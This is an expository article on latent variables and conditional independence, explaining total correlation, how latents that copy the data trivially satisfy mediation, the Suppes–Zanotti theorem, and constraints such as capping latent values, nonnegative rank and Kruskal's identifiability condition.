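# Trivial latent variables and the constraints that rule them out

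## Latent variables and the demand for conditional independence

A latent variable is a quantity, not directly measured, that a model adds to explain how the measured variables vary together. For example, psychologists infer intelligence from test scores, and pollsters infer political leanings from questionnaire answers. A common criterion for a good latent variable is conditional independence, which means that among cases with the same latent value, knowing one measured variable should not help predict another.

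A latent variable that merely copies the data satisfies the demand for conditional independence, so a search for hidden structure that uses this criterion needs a further constraint, such as a limit on the number of values the latent can take or on the information it can hold. Different constraints favour different latents, and comparing them takes some probability and a little information theory.

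### Observables, joint distributions and latents

The measured variables X1, ..., Xn are the observables. Their joint distribution P(X) assigns a probability to every combination of values they can take. The problem starts from a known P(X), so estimating it from a limited sample is outside its scope.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave an example with two observables, and the numbers used here come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020). The leading lady and the leading man of a small theatre troupe eat at the same restaurants, and the food is tainted on one night in ten. On those nights each falls ill with probability 0.8, independently of the other. On all other nights the probability is 0.1 each. Summing over the two kinds of night gives the joint distribution in the middle column below.

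| Who is ill | Probability | Probability of tainted food, given who is ill |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.073 | 0.877 |
| Only the leading lady | 0.097 | 0.165 |
| Only the leading man | 0.097 | 0.165 |
| Neither | 0.733 | 0.005 |

Each actor is ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on about 2.9% of nights (0.17 × 0.17), but both are actually ill on 7.3%.

The right-hand column makes the tainted food a latent in the formal sense. A latent Λ is any extra variable with a conditional distribution P(Λ | X), a rule that gives the probability of each latent value for each combination of observed values. Multiplying P(X) by P(Λ | X) gives a joint distribution over the observables and the latent, and summing over the latent's values returns the original P(X). Any such rule is allowed, whether it is deterministic or includes randomness of its own. The rule here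 includes randomness, since even when both actors are ill, there is a 12.3% chance that the food was fine.

The restaurant story runs in the other direction, from food to illness. So do most latent variable models, which first draw a value of the latent and then draw each observable given that value. Bayes' rule converts that description into a table like the one above. Ver Steeg (2017), in *Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation*, asks when one can "flip the arrows" and treat a latent built from the data as what generates the data. For a single latent, the condition is that the observables are independent given its value.

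### Measuring dependence

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a variable is the average of log2(1/p) over its values, where p is the probability of each value:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log2(1/p(x)).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads one time in ten has 0.469 bits. Joint entropy applies the same formula to combinations of values, so two independent fair coins have a joint entropy of 2 bits. Conditional entropy, H(X1 | X2) = H(X1, X2) − H(X2), is the uncertainty about X1 that remains, on average, after learning X2. It is zero if X1 is an exact copy of X2.

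Mutual information compares two variables taken separately with the same two taken together:

I(X1; X2) = H(X1) + H(X2) − H(X1, X2).

Mutual information is zero exactly when the variables are independent. Two copies of one fair coin have mutual information 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. The two actors' illnesses have only 0.058 bits, because both are rare.

Conditional mutual information, I(X1; X2 | Λ), is the mutual information of X1 and X2 within each value of Λ, averaged over those values and weighted by probability. It is zero for the two actors when the latent is tainted food. Conditioning can also create dependence. For example, two independent fair coin tosses have zero mutual information, but if Λ is whether they match, then given Λ each toss determines the other, and the conditional mutual information is 1 bit.

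For more than two observables the usual measure is total correlation, which Ver Steeg traces to a 1960 paper by Satosi Watanabe:

TC(X) = H(X1) + ... + H(Xn) − H(X1, ..., Xn).

Total correlation is the average number of extra bits per observation that an ideal code would use if its designer assumed the observables were independent. It is zero only when the observables are independent, and for two observables it equals their mutual information. Three copies of one fair coin flip have a total correlation of 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

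Putting a condition on every entropy in this formula gives the leftover dependence, the total correlation that remains given the latent:

TC(X | Λ) = H(X1 | Λ) + ... + H(Xn | Λ) − H(X1, ..., Xn | Λ).

With two observables it equals the conditional mutual information. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*, score a latent by the difference between the two totals, which they rewrite in terms of what the latent has to do with each observable:

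TC(X) − TC(X | Λ) = I(X1; Λ) + ... + I(Xn; Λ) − I(X; Λ).

The last term is the information that Λ holds about all the observables jointly. The score is high when many observables share the same information about Λ, because the sum counts that information repeatedly and the last term subtracts it only once. The score can also be negative. For the matching coins, neither coin alone has any mutual information with Λ, but the pair has 1 bit, so the score is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. This means that conditioning on Λ adds 1 bit of dependence between the coins.

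A latent with no leftover dependence is a mediator, the term that Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use. Given the value of a mediator, the joint distribution of the observables is simply the product of their separate distributions:

P(X1, ..., Xn | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × ... × P(Xn | Λ).

When the equality holds only approximately, TC(X | Λ) measures how far it is from holding exactly, so it is also called the mediation error. Searching for hidden structure then becomes the optimisation problem of choosing P(Λ | X), given P(X), so that TC(X | Λ) is zero or at least small.

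### Why researchers look for mediators

One motive is the search for causes. In *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956, Reichenbach proposed that if two events are positively correlated and neither causes the other, then they have an earlier common cause that makes them conditionally independent. The cause "screens off" one event from the other. A falling barometer and a storm both follow from a drop in atmospheric pressure; given the drop, a storm is equally likely whether the barometer works or is broken. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) gives an example from signal processing, in which two microphones record one speaker. Each recording contains the voice plus its own noise, and given the voice, neither recording helps predict the other. Trying to recover the voice from the recordings alone therefore means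 looking for a mediator.

A mediator is only a candidate cause, however. Reichenbach also required a common cause to come before its effects and to raise the probability of each, and conditional independence does not guarantee either. Philosophers also dispute whether every common cause screens off its effects. Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process makes a useful chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant exactly when it makes the chemical. Starting the process is a common cause of both, but once it has started, they occur together with probability 0.8, whereas independence would require 0.64. Clark Glymour replied that no such factory exists, which is a good defence of Reichenbach's principle as an empirical generalisation but not as a truth about the concept of a cause.

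The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a qualification that matters for simplifying a latent. Suppose the two actors also shared a damp dressing room that made people ill. Neither the food nor the room alone would then screen off one illness from the other, but the two together would. More generally, a mediator cannot be expected to remain one after several of its values are merged.

In statistics, the same demand defines latent class models, which go back to work by Paul Lazarsfeld in 1950. These models assume that each person belongs to one of a few unobserved classes and that a person's answers to different questions are independent given the class. Statisticians call the second assumption local independence. *Latent Variables Analysis in Person-Oriented Research* (von Eye, Wiedermann and von Weber, 2023) describes the classes as variables that explain the covariation of the observed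 ones. It cites a survey of self-perceived health in which respondents fell into three classes based on their answers about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety.

Real data often violate local independence. Lee and Gu (2026) point out in *Beyond Local Independence* that survey questions with similar wording or on the same topic can remain dependent even among people of the same political type, and so can neighbouring markers on a genome. Ignoring this dependence can distort both the estimates and the assignment of people to classes. Lee and Gu relax the requirement by sorting the variables into blocks, allowing dependence within a block, and requiring independence given the class only between blocks. Another remedy would be to use a richer latent that also absorbs the remaining dependence, but it would need more classes, and they would be harder to interpret. Choosing between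 the two involves a judgement about how much information a latent should be allowed to hold.

Other methods drop the assumption of a particular model and minimise leftover dependence directly. Ver Steeg and Galstyan search over all rules P(Λ | X) with a fixed number of latent values, and extend the search to several latents, each accounting for its own group of observables. They applied the method, CorEx, to a personality questionnaire in which about ten thousand people rated fifty statements. It sorted the statements into five groups that exactly matched the five personality traits the test was designed to measure. The standard clustering methods they tried did not recover the groups exactly, even when given the correct number.

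A third motive comes from work on natural abstractions, which asks why different minds so often arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about the observables but may use different latents. The only requirement is that each latent be a mediator. The standard example is the unknown bias of a die: each roll is some evidence about the bias and therefore about the other rolls, but given the bias the rolls are independent. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. An answer would bear on whether people can translate an AI system's internal concepts into their own, and on whether the concepts of a scientific theory will survive into its successor. Their answer is that Alice can be sure if her latent is a natural latent, which is a mediator that can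 also be read off from each observable alone.

The three groups want different things from the same formula. A scientist looking for a cause cares whether the mediator corresponds to something in the world, while a statistician can accept a convenient summary of the population. Wentworth and Lorell need a latent that has a fixed relation to every other mediator, which is a much stronger requirement than conditional independence.

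### Four test distributions

Four small distributions are enough to distinguish the proposed constraints. The variables in all four are fair bits, meaning each is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

In the shared bit example, A, B and C are independent fair bits, and the observables are X1 = (A, B) and X2 = (A, C). Both observables contain A, while only X1 contains B and only X2 contains C.

The noisy copy has a fair bit X1 and a second bit X2, which is a copy of X1 flipped with probability 0.1. The pairs 00 and 11 have probability 0.45 each, and 01 and 10 have 0.05 each. Karakasis and Saad use both distributions, and take the noisy copy, usually called the doubly symmetric binary source, from the information theorist Aaron Wyner.

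In the example of the three pairwise bits, U, V and T are independent fair bits, and the observables are X1 = (U, V), X2 = (V, T) and X3 = (T, U). Each pair of observables shares one bit, but no bit is common to all three.

The parity triple consists of two independent fair bits, X1 and X2, and their exclusive-or X3, which is 1 when X1 and X2 differ and 0 when they agree. Any two of the three variables are independent, but together they determine the third. *Maximizing Multivariate Information with Error-Correcting Codes* (2018) notes that in parity distributions generally, the dependence appears only when one considers all the variables together.

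| Distribution | Entropy of each observable | Joint entropy | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bit | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Noisy copy | 1 | 1.469 | 0.531 |
| Three pairwise bits | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Parity triple | 1 | 2 | 1 |

All figures are in bits. The shared bit and the parity triple have the same total correlation, although the dependence in the first is a single bit that can be read from either observable, while the dependence in the second can't be detected from any observable alone. James and Crutchfield (2016), in *Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information*, give a sharper example. They compare the three pairwise bits with a distribution in which each observable holds one bit common to all three and one bit from a parity triple. The two distributions have the same entropy for every subset of the observables, and therefore the same mutual informations, conditional or not,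 and the same total correlation of 3 bits, yet their structures have little in common.

Total correlation therefore measures how much dependence a latent has to remove, but it does not determine the latent's form. Even for two bits, there are many possible rules P(Λ | X), and we still need to find which of them remove all the dependence.

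## Latents that succeed by copying the data

One rule P(Λ | X) removes all the dependence from any joint distribution: let the latent be a copy of the observables, Λ = X. To see why, suppose that Λ has the value (x1, ..., xn). Then X1 equals x1 with probability 1, X2 equals x2 with probability 1, and so on. The product of these probabilities is 1, and so is the joint probability that all the observables have those values at once. The joint distribution given Λ is therefore the product of the separate ones, which is the definition of a mediator. In terms of entropy, knowing Λ leaves no uncertainty about any observable, alone or together with the others, so every term of the leftover dependence is zero:

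TC(X | Λ) = 0 + ... + 0 − 0 = 0.

For the two actors, the copy has four values: both ill, only the leading lady ill, only the leading man ill, and neither ill. If the value is "both ill", we already know that each actor is ill, so learning about one tells us nothing new about the other. The latent explains the coincidence only by restating who was ill.

A copy also gets the highest possible score on the measure that Ver Steeg and Galstyan use, TC(X) − TC(X | Λ), because it makes the second term zero. They note that the score reaches its maximum at some finite number of latent values. One reason is that a copy needs only one value for each combination of observed values that can occur.

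### Leaving out one observable

A copy can omit one of the observables and still be a mediator. Let Λ = (X1, ..., Xn−1). Given Λ, only Xn can still vary, and there is nothing left for it to vary with. The uncertainty about all the observables together is then just the uncertainty about Xn:

TC(X | Λ) = H(Xn | Λ) − H(Xn | Λ) = 0.

This calculation relies only on Λ determining n − 1 of the observables. Any latent that determines all but one of the observables is therefore a mediator, whatever else it contains. A latent is trivial if this is the only reason it is a mediator.

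With two observables, a latent that copies either one accounts for all the dependence between them. Kocaoglu, Shakkottai and colleagues (2018) start from this fact in *Entropic Latent Variable Discovery* and add that such a latent is as complex as the observable it copies. They want to use the joint distribution to tell whether one variable directly affects the other or a hidden common cause explains all the dependence. If any latent is allowed, the data can never rule out a hidden cause, because a copy is always available.

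The theatre example has the same problem. The leading man is ill on 43% of the nights when the leading lady is ill and on 12% of the other nights. Within either group of nights her condition is constant, so it can't be correlated with his. Her illness is therefore a mediator with two values, just like the tainted food. Reichenbach's condition on timing would exclude it, but the joint distribution contains no information about timing. Wentworth and Lorell's proof that only a natural latent guarantees translation relies on copies of a single observable, because Bob must be free to choose X1 or X2 as his latent.

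A copy that omits two observables usually leaves some dependence between them. In the example of the three pairwise bits, a copy of X1 = (U, V) leaves X2 and X3 sharing the bit T, so 1 bit of dependence remains. The table gives the entropy of each kind of copy and the dependence it removes.

| Distribution | Copy of all observables | Copy of all but one | Total correlation removed |
|---|---|---|---|
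| Shared bit | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Noisy copy | 1.469 | 1 | 0.531 |
| Three pairwise bits | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Parity triple | 2 | 2 | 1 |

All figures are in bits. In the last two rows, omitting an observable does not reduce the copy's entropy because the other two determine it. In the shared bit example, even the smaller copy has more entropy than a mediator needs, because the bit A is a mediator by itself and has an entropy of 1 bit.

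### The Suppes–Zanotti theorem

In *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?* (1981), the philosophers Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti used the copy to prove a general theorem about common causes. For observables that each take the value 1 or −1, a latent that makes them conditionally independent exists exactly when they have a joint distribution.

If such a latent exists, then multiplying the separate distributions P(Xi | Λ) and averaging over the values of Λ produces a joint distribution. Conversely, given a joint distribution, Suppes and Zanotti constructed a latent. Each observable divides the set of possible outcomes into two parts, one where it is 1 and one where it is −1. Overlaying all n divisions gives 2^n cells, one for each combination of values, and the latent assigns a different number to each cell. Every observable is constant within a cell, so the observables are conditionally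 independent given the latent. Since the cell's number determines the value of every observable, this latent is a copy of the data under new labels.

Suppes and Zanotti wrote that the "artificial character" of the latent "severely limits its scientific interest", and that the mere theoretical existence of a common cause is often of no interest. They also gave an example of a mediator that does not copy the data, though the theorem gives no reason to prefer it to a copy. Take two normally distributed variables with a positive correlation ρ, and a third, jointly normal with them, that has a correlation of √ρ with each. With the third held fixed, the remaining correlation between the first two is proportional to ρ − √ρ × √ρ, which is zero. Because the variables are jointly normal, this makes the first two independent given the third. If ρ is 0.49, the latent has a correlation of 0.7 with each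 observable, and the two observables together account for only about two thirds of its variance.

Suppes, de Barros and Oas (1996), in *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden-Variable Theorems and Counterexamples*, state the theorem for any finite or continuous observables and call the construction of the latent "purely mathematical". They also give a case in which one further requirement makes the search for a latent informative. Suppose that X and Y take the values 1 and −1 and that swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The further requirement is that X and Y have the same average, m(Λ), given each value of the mediator Λ. The average of XY is then the average of m(Λ)², which cannot be less than the square of the average of m(Λ), so X and Y cannot be negatively correlated. For example, a copy of the data is a mediator for two coins that always land on opposite sides, but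 no mediator for these coins meets the further requirement.

The theorem has more content in quantum physics, where the joint distribution can fail to exist. An experimenter cannot measure every property of a particle at once, so different runs give the correlations of different pairs, and there may be no joint distribution that fits all of them. Suppes and colleagues give the example of three variables with values 1 and −1, averages of zero and a correlation of −1/2 between each pair. At least two of the three values must always agree, so the sum of the three pairwise products is never less than −1, but these correlations would require it to average −1.5. For four such variables, two measured on each of two particles, a joint distribution exists exactly when the correlations satisfy the inequalities of Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, and quantum mechanics predicts correlations that violate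 them. In ordinary data analysis P(X) is given, so a joint distribution always exists and the theorem guarantees only a latent that copies the data.

### The same copy in psychological testing

Psychometricians encountered the problem in item response theory, which models a person's answers to test questions as depending on an unobserved ability. *Progress in Characterizing Strictly Unidimensional IRT Representations* (Junker, 1990) lists three standard assumptions: the answers are independent given the ability, greater ability never lowers the chance of a correct answer, and the ability has far fewer dimensions than the test has questions. It shows that dropping any one of these assumptions lets the model fit every possible distribution of right and wrong answers.

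Without a limit on dimensions, the "ability" can be a list with one entry per question, 1 if the person answered it correctly and 0 if not. Junker credits this version of the copy to Paul Holland and Paul Rosenbaum, and to William Stout. It satisfies the monotonicity assumption, since raising an entry from 0 to 1 can only turn a wrong answer into a right one. Junker says such variables are "not latent at all", because the answers determine them completely.

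All three assumptions together do restrict the data. Holland and Rosenbaum (1985), in *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models IRT*, proved that a one-dimensional latent with monotonicity and conditional independence implies conditional association, a strong form of positive dependence. On a test, for example, scores that increase with correct answers cannot be negatively correlated, even among people selected by their answers to other questions. The parity triple violates this condition because X1 and X2 always differ when X3 is 1, so none of its mediators is both one-dimensional and monotone.

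### Digits, row numbers and noise

Without monotonicity, limiting the number of dimensions does not prevent copying, because a single real number can have unlimited digits and so can encode any number of observables. Junker describes an encoding, which he traces to Suppes and Zanotti, that uses the answers as the binary digits of a fraction. Someone who answers the first and third of three questions correctly gets 0.101 in binary, or 0.625. Continuous observables can be encoded in a similar way by interleaving their decimal digits. For example, 0.3141 and 0.2718 become 0.32174118, and taking alternate digits recovers both. The binary encoding is far from monotone. As the fraction for three questions rises from 0 to 0.875, the answer to the third question switches between wrong and right at every step.

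The *Autoencoders* chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning*, by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, contains a similar warning. An autoencoder is a neural network that converts its input into a code and tries to reconstruct the input from it. In theory, a powerful enough encoder could give each training example its own code, even if the code has only one dimension. The network would then reproduce its training data without learning anything useful about their distribution.

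In a finite sample, the simplest code of this kind is Λ, the row number in the data table. If we treat the observed frequencies as the joint distribution, every observable is constant given Λ, so no dependence remains. If several people gave identical answers, the rule P(Λ | X) picks one of their rows at random, which the definition of a latent allows. For the personality questionnaire that Ver Steeg and Galstyan analysed, the row number has an entropy of about 13.3 bits and removes all the dependence among the ratings, but it contains no personality traits and is undefined for the next person who takes the test.

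Randomness that has nothing to do with the data is harmless in any mediator, not just in a copy. Let Λ be a mediator and let N be noise that is independent of Λ and the observables together. Then

P(X | Λ, N) = P(X | Λ),

so the pair (Λ, N) is a mediator too. For example, tainted food together with the results of a hundred coin tosses makes the actors' illnesses independent just as well as tainted food alone. The entropy of the latent rises from 0.469 bits to 100.469 bits, while its information about the observables stays the same. As a result, no distribution has a unique mediator, and there is no upper limit on a mediator's entropy.

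### When more information adds dependence

A latent can become a worse mediator when it holds more information. A constant latent, which has only one value, mediates between two independent bits. Adding their exclusive-or to the latent creates 1 bit of dependence between them conditional on the latent, as with the matching coins. Adding one of the two bits as well removes that dependence.

The table gives a longer sequence of the same kind for the shared bit example, where X1 = (A, B) and X2 = (A, C). Each latent contains everything in the one above it.

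| Latent | Entropy | Leftover dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| A, and the exclusive-or of B and C | 2 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 0 |

The figures are again in bits. The exclusive-or of B and C is independent of X1 and of X2 individually, but not of the two together, so someone who checked it against each observable separately would mistake it for harmless noise. Once it and A are known, the private bit in X1 determines the private bit in X2. The latent in the third row therefore leaves as much dependence between X1 and X2 as the constant latent does, despite its 2 bits of entropy.

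A latent that copies all but one of the observables remains a mediator whatever information is added to it. The more informative latent A, which isolates what the observables share, can stop being a mediator when a single bit is added. A search that rewards only low remaining dependence among the observables does not favor A over the copy, and a search that moves from one to the other in small steps may have to pass through latents that leave more dependence than either.

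### Where copying is the only exact answer

The shared bit example has an obvious alternative to copying, but some distributions have none. In the clearest case, the parity triple, the only possible combinations of X1, X2 and X3 are 000, 011, 101 and 110. Changing any single bit gives a combination that never occurs.

Given any value of a mediator that has positive probability, the three bits are independent. If two combinations were still possible given that value, such as 000 and 011, then X2 could be 1 while X1 and X3 could each be 0. By independence, 010 would also be possible, but it never occurs. The same argument works for every pair of allowed combinations, because replacing one bit of the first with the differing bit from the second always gives a combination that never occurs. Each such value therefore allows just one combination, so every exact mediator determines all the data.

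A mediator for the parity triple must therefore have at least four values and at least 2 bits of entropy. A copy of any two observables meets both minimums exactly. Every other exact mediator is this copy with its values relabeled and possibly subdivided by extra randomness.

The information a mediator must contain grows with the number of bits. If n bits are uniformly distributed over all the combinations with an even number of ones, the same proof shows that a mediator must identify which of the 2^(n−1) combinations occurred. That takes n − 1 bits of information, although the total correlation is n − (n − 1) = 1 bit for every n. With 20 observables, a mediator needs 19 bits to remove one bit of dependence. The constant latent contains no information and leaves only that one bit of dependence, so it can be the best choice once small errors are acceptable.

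In *Mixture decompositions of exponential families using a decomposition of their sample spaces*, Montúfar (2010) proves that 2^(n−1) is the smallest number of product distributions that can be mixed to produce every distribution of n bits. A latent that copies all the observables but one shows that this many are enough, since each of its values leaves only one bit free to vary. Parity shows that fewer are not always enough. If the combinations of n bits are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, the combinations possible under a product distribution always form a complete face, which may be a single corner, an edge, a square or something larger. No edge joins two corners of even parity, so when only even-parity combinations can occur, each product distribution in the mixture can cover just one of the 2^(n−1) even corners. For ten bits, counting free parameters would suggest 94 product distributions,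 but 512 are needed.

Accepting an approximation to the parity distribution does not help much either. In *Latent-Kernel Discrete Flow Maps for Few-Step Generation*, Ahmed, Fan and colleagues (2026) study text generators that choose several words at once by drawing a shared latent with M values and then choosing each word independently. They prove that, for ε below 1/3, such a mixture can come within total variation distance ε of the parity distribution of d bits only if M exceeds (1 − 3ε) × 2^(d−1). Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For 20 bits and an ε of 0.1, the latent needs more than 367,000 values.

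The three pairwise bits also force the latent to copy the data, for a simpler reason. X1 and X2 both contain V, so they remain dependent given the latent unless it determines V. Likewise, the other two pairs require it to determine T and U, and the three bits together are all the data. Unlike anything in the parity triple, each bit here has a clear role as the link between two observables.

A latent that copies the data can also describe the system correctly. Suppose a hallway lamp has a switch at each end and is on exactly when the switches are in different positions. If people set the switches independently and at random, the switches and the lamp form a parity triple. The positions of the two switches are a mediator that copies two of the three observables, and they fully and correctly explain how the lamp works. There is no simpler hidden cause. A constraint that excluded every copy would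 leave this system without an exact mediator, so copying alone is not a reason to reject a latent. In the shared bit example, the copy is objectionable because A also mediates between the observables with 1 bit instead of 3, and the conditional independence requirement does not take this difference into account.

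## Limiting the number of values the latent can take

In the shared bit example, the latent A has two values, a copy of X1 has four, and a copy of both observables has eight. We can therefore exclude the copies directly by limiting the latent to at most k values. Latent class models do this, and so does CorEx, Ver Steeg and Galstyan's method.

### A sum of k product distributions

If Λ is a mediator with k values, averaging over those values gives back the joint distribution:

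P(x1, ..., xn) = Σ P(λ) × P(x1 | λ) × ... × P(xn | λ).

The sum has k terms, each a product distribution multiplied by a weight. Conversely, if P(X) is a weighted sum of k product distributions, the weights can serve as the probabilities of k latent values, and Bayes' rule then gives P(Λ | X). *Probability matrices, non-negative rank, and parameterizations of mixture models* (Carlini and Rapallo, 2009) illustrates the case of two observables with k pairs of dice. Someone picks a pair at random, according to the weights, and rolls both dice. The two results are dependent for anyone who does not know which pair was picked.

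For the two actors, the sum has one term for nights with tainted food and one for all other nights:

| | Both ill | Only the leading lady | Only the leading man | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tainted food | 0.064 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Other nights | 0.009 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.729 |
| Sum | 0.073 | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.733 |

The joint probabilities of two observables form a matrix, with a row for each value of X1 and a column for each value of X2. Writing this matrix as a sum of k product distributions is equivalent to writing it as the product of two smaller matrices without negative entries, which is called nonnegative matrix factorization. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, show how the same factorization finds topics in a collection of texts. The observables are a word and the document it appears in, and the latent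 is a topic that makes them independent. With more than two observables, the matrix becomes a tensor, an array with more dimensions, and *Border Ranks of Positive and Invariant Tensor Decompositions* (2023) proves the equivalence for any number of observables.

The nonnegative rank of a joint distribution is the smallest k for which such a sum exists, and so the fewest values a mediator can have. It is never smaller than the ordinary rank of linear algebra, which allows negative terms, and it can be larger. Carlini and Rapallo give a matrix with rank 3 and nonnegative rank 4, which has a simple interpretation. X1 consists of two fair bits, and X2 reports one of them, chosen at random, along with which one it is. Consider these four combinations:

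- X1 is 00, and X2 reports that the first bit is 0.
- X1 is 01, and X2 reports that the second bit is 1.
- X1 is 10, and X2 reports that the second bit is 0.
- X1 is 11, and X2 reports that the first bit is 1.

If one latent value allowed two outcomes on the list, conditional independence would also allow X1 from either outcome to occur with X2 from the other. At least one of these swaps is impossible for any two outcomes on the list, so each outcome needs its own latent value, and a mediator needs at least four values. A copy of either observable has four. The shared bit example has the same entropies and the same 1 bit of mutual information, but it needs only two latent values.

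A cap on k excludes distributions only if it is small enough. For two observables, a copy of the one with fewer values is always a mediator, so the cap can exclude a distribution only if it is below that number of values. For n binary observables, the cap must be below 2^(n−1), and Montúfar extends this threshold to q^(n−1) for observables with q values each. With fifty yes-or-no questions, the threshold is 2^49, or more than 560 trillion, so any k a researcher would use rules out some distributions. It does not necessarily rule out copying for a given distribution, as the test distributions show.

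| Distribution | Nonnegative rank | Values of the smallest trivial latent |
|---|---|---|
| Shared bit | 2 | 4 |
| Noisy copy | 2 | 2 |
| Three pairwise bits | 8 | 8 |
| Parity triple | 4 | 4 |

Only in the shared bit example does a cap at the nonnegative rank exclude every trivial latent.

### Too few values, just enough and too many

When k is below the nonnegative rank, no latent with k values is a mediator, so the task becomes finding the k-valued latent with the least leftover dependence. In *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization and I-Divergence Alternating Minimization*, Finesso and Spreij prove a result for two observables that turns this task into a more familiar problem. The result uses the divergence of P from an approximation Q, which is the average of log2(P/Q) under P and is zero only when P = Q.

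For a given latent Λ, the closest distribution in which the observables are independent given Λ is the product of P(Λ) and all the P(Xi | Λ). The divergence of P(X, Λ) from this product is the leftover dependence, TC(X | Λ). Finesso and Spreij show that the minimum leftover dependence over all latents with k values equals the minimum divergence of P(X) from a sum of k product distributions. When P(X) consists of observed frequencies, the sum with the least divergence also has the highest likelihood. Fitting a latent class model by maximum likelihood therefore finds the k-valued latent with the least leftover dependence, provided the fit reaches the true maximum.

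The parity triple needs a latent with four values. A latent with only three can give 000 and 011 a value each and merge 101 with 110 in the third. In the merged value, X1 is always 1 and X2 and X3 always differ, which leaves 1 bit of dependence. That value occurs half the time, so the average dependence left is 0.5 bits. A latent with two values that copies X1 leaves the full 1 bit, the same as a constant latent. Finesso and Spreij note that the best approximation with k + 1 terms does not generally contain the best one with k terms, so a researcher who raises k has to start the search again.

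When the number of latent values equals the nonnegative rank, at least one exact mediator exists. With more values there are always infinitely many, because a coin toss independent of the data can split any latent value in two, and the coin can have any bias. In the shared bit example, a latent with three values could split the case A = 1 by such a coin toss or according to B. With four values, the latent could again be a copy of X1 or X2.

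### Counting parameters

Even when k equals the nonnegative rank, several latents may fit. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the distribution of the observables determines its parameters, apart from the labels of the latent values. Counting parameters gives a first indication of whether a model is identifiable.

For the noisy copy with k = 2, the model has five free parameters: the probability that Λ is 1 and, for each of the two observables, the probability that it is 1 given each value of Λ. A joint distribution of two bits has only three, because its four probabilities add up to 1, so it leaves two of the model's parameters undetermined.

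*On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization* (Vavasis, 2007) develops a geometric argument for matrices of any rank. The argument shows what these latents look like. In the noisy copy, X2 is 1 with probability 0.1 or 0.9, depending on X1. Each of these values is a weighted average of the probabilities that X2 is 1 given Λ = 0 and given Λ = 1, so one of those two probabilities must lie between 0 and 0.1 and the other between 0.9 and 1. Any choice within these ranges gives an exact mediator and determines all its other probabilities. Four such mediators are below.

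| Mediator | P(Λ = 1) | P(X1 = 1), given Λ = 0 and Λ = 1 | P(X2 = 1), given Λ = 0 and Λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of X1 | 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Copy of X2 | 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 and 1 |
| Symmetric | 0.5 | 0.053 and 0.947 | 0.053 and 0.947 |
| Lopsided | 0.444 | 0.1 and 1 | 0.1 and 1 |

Wyner's criterion of least information selects the symmetric latent. With the lopsided latent, both bits are always 1 when Λ is 1, and otherwise each is 1 with probability 0.1. All four reproduce the joint distribution exactly, so no amount of data on X1 and X2 can favour one of them. The same is true of the tainted food and the leading lady's illness.

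Observables with more values do not, in general, help determine the latent. If X1 has I values and X2 has J, a latent with k values has k(I + J) − k − 1 free numbers. Carlini and Rapallo show that joint distributions of rank k have at most k(I + J) − k² − 1 dimensions, so at least k(k − 1) numbers remain free (20 when k = 5), however large I and J are. This freedom exists because, as Fu and colleagues point out, inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the two factors leaves their product unchanged. Only the ban on negative entries limits which matrices one can insert.

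With a third binary observable, the counts match for k = 2. The latent's distribution takes one number and the three observables take two each, which makes seven, and a joint distribution of three bits also has seven free probabilities. Equal counts don't guarantee a fit, since no latent with two values can fit the parity triple, which is also a distribution of three bits. Nor does having more free probabilities than parameters guarantee that the data determine the parameters. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2008) cites a model that Leo Goodman studied, with three classes and four yes-or-no observables. The model has 14 free numbers and the joint distribution has 15, but the distributions the model can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so at least one number always stays undetermined.

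### Kruskal's condition

Joseph Kruskal found a condition in the 1970s that does guarantee a unique latent. For each observable, write a table with one row for each latent value, containing the distribution of the observable given that value. The table's Kruskal rank is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent, which means that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights. For three observables with Kruskal ranks I1, I2 and I3, the latent is unique up to relabelling if

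I1 + I2 + I3 ≥ 2k + 2.

When k is 2, an observable has Kruskal rank 2 if its distribution differs between the two latent values. The ranks of three such observables sum to 6, the minimum Kruskal's condition requires.

Suppose a third member of the troupe eats at the same restaurants and falls ill at the same rates as the two actors. The condition then holds, so tainted food is the only mediator with two values. The leading lady's illness no longer works as a mediator, because on the nights when she is ill the other two people's illnesses remain dependent. A copy of two people's illnesses would work, but the cap excludes it because it has four values. If the third observable were an unrelated coin toss instead, its Kruskal rank would be 1, the sum would be 5, and the two numbers would again be undetermined.

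Allman and colleagues extend the result to more observables by sorting them into three groups and treating each group as one large observable. For n yes-or-no observables and k classes, they prove that the parameters are generically identifiable if

n ≥ 2⌈log2 k⌉ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. "Generically" means that the exceptions take up zero volume in the space of parameters. Ten questions are enough for 16 classes, far fewer than the 512 with which a latent class model can fit every distribution.

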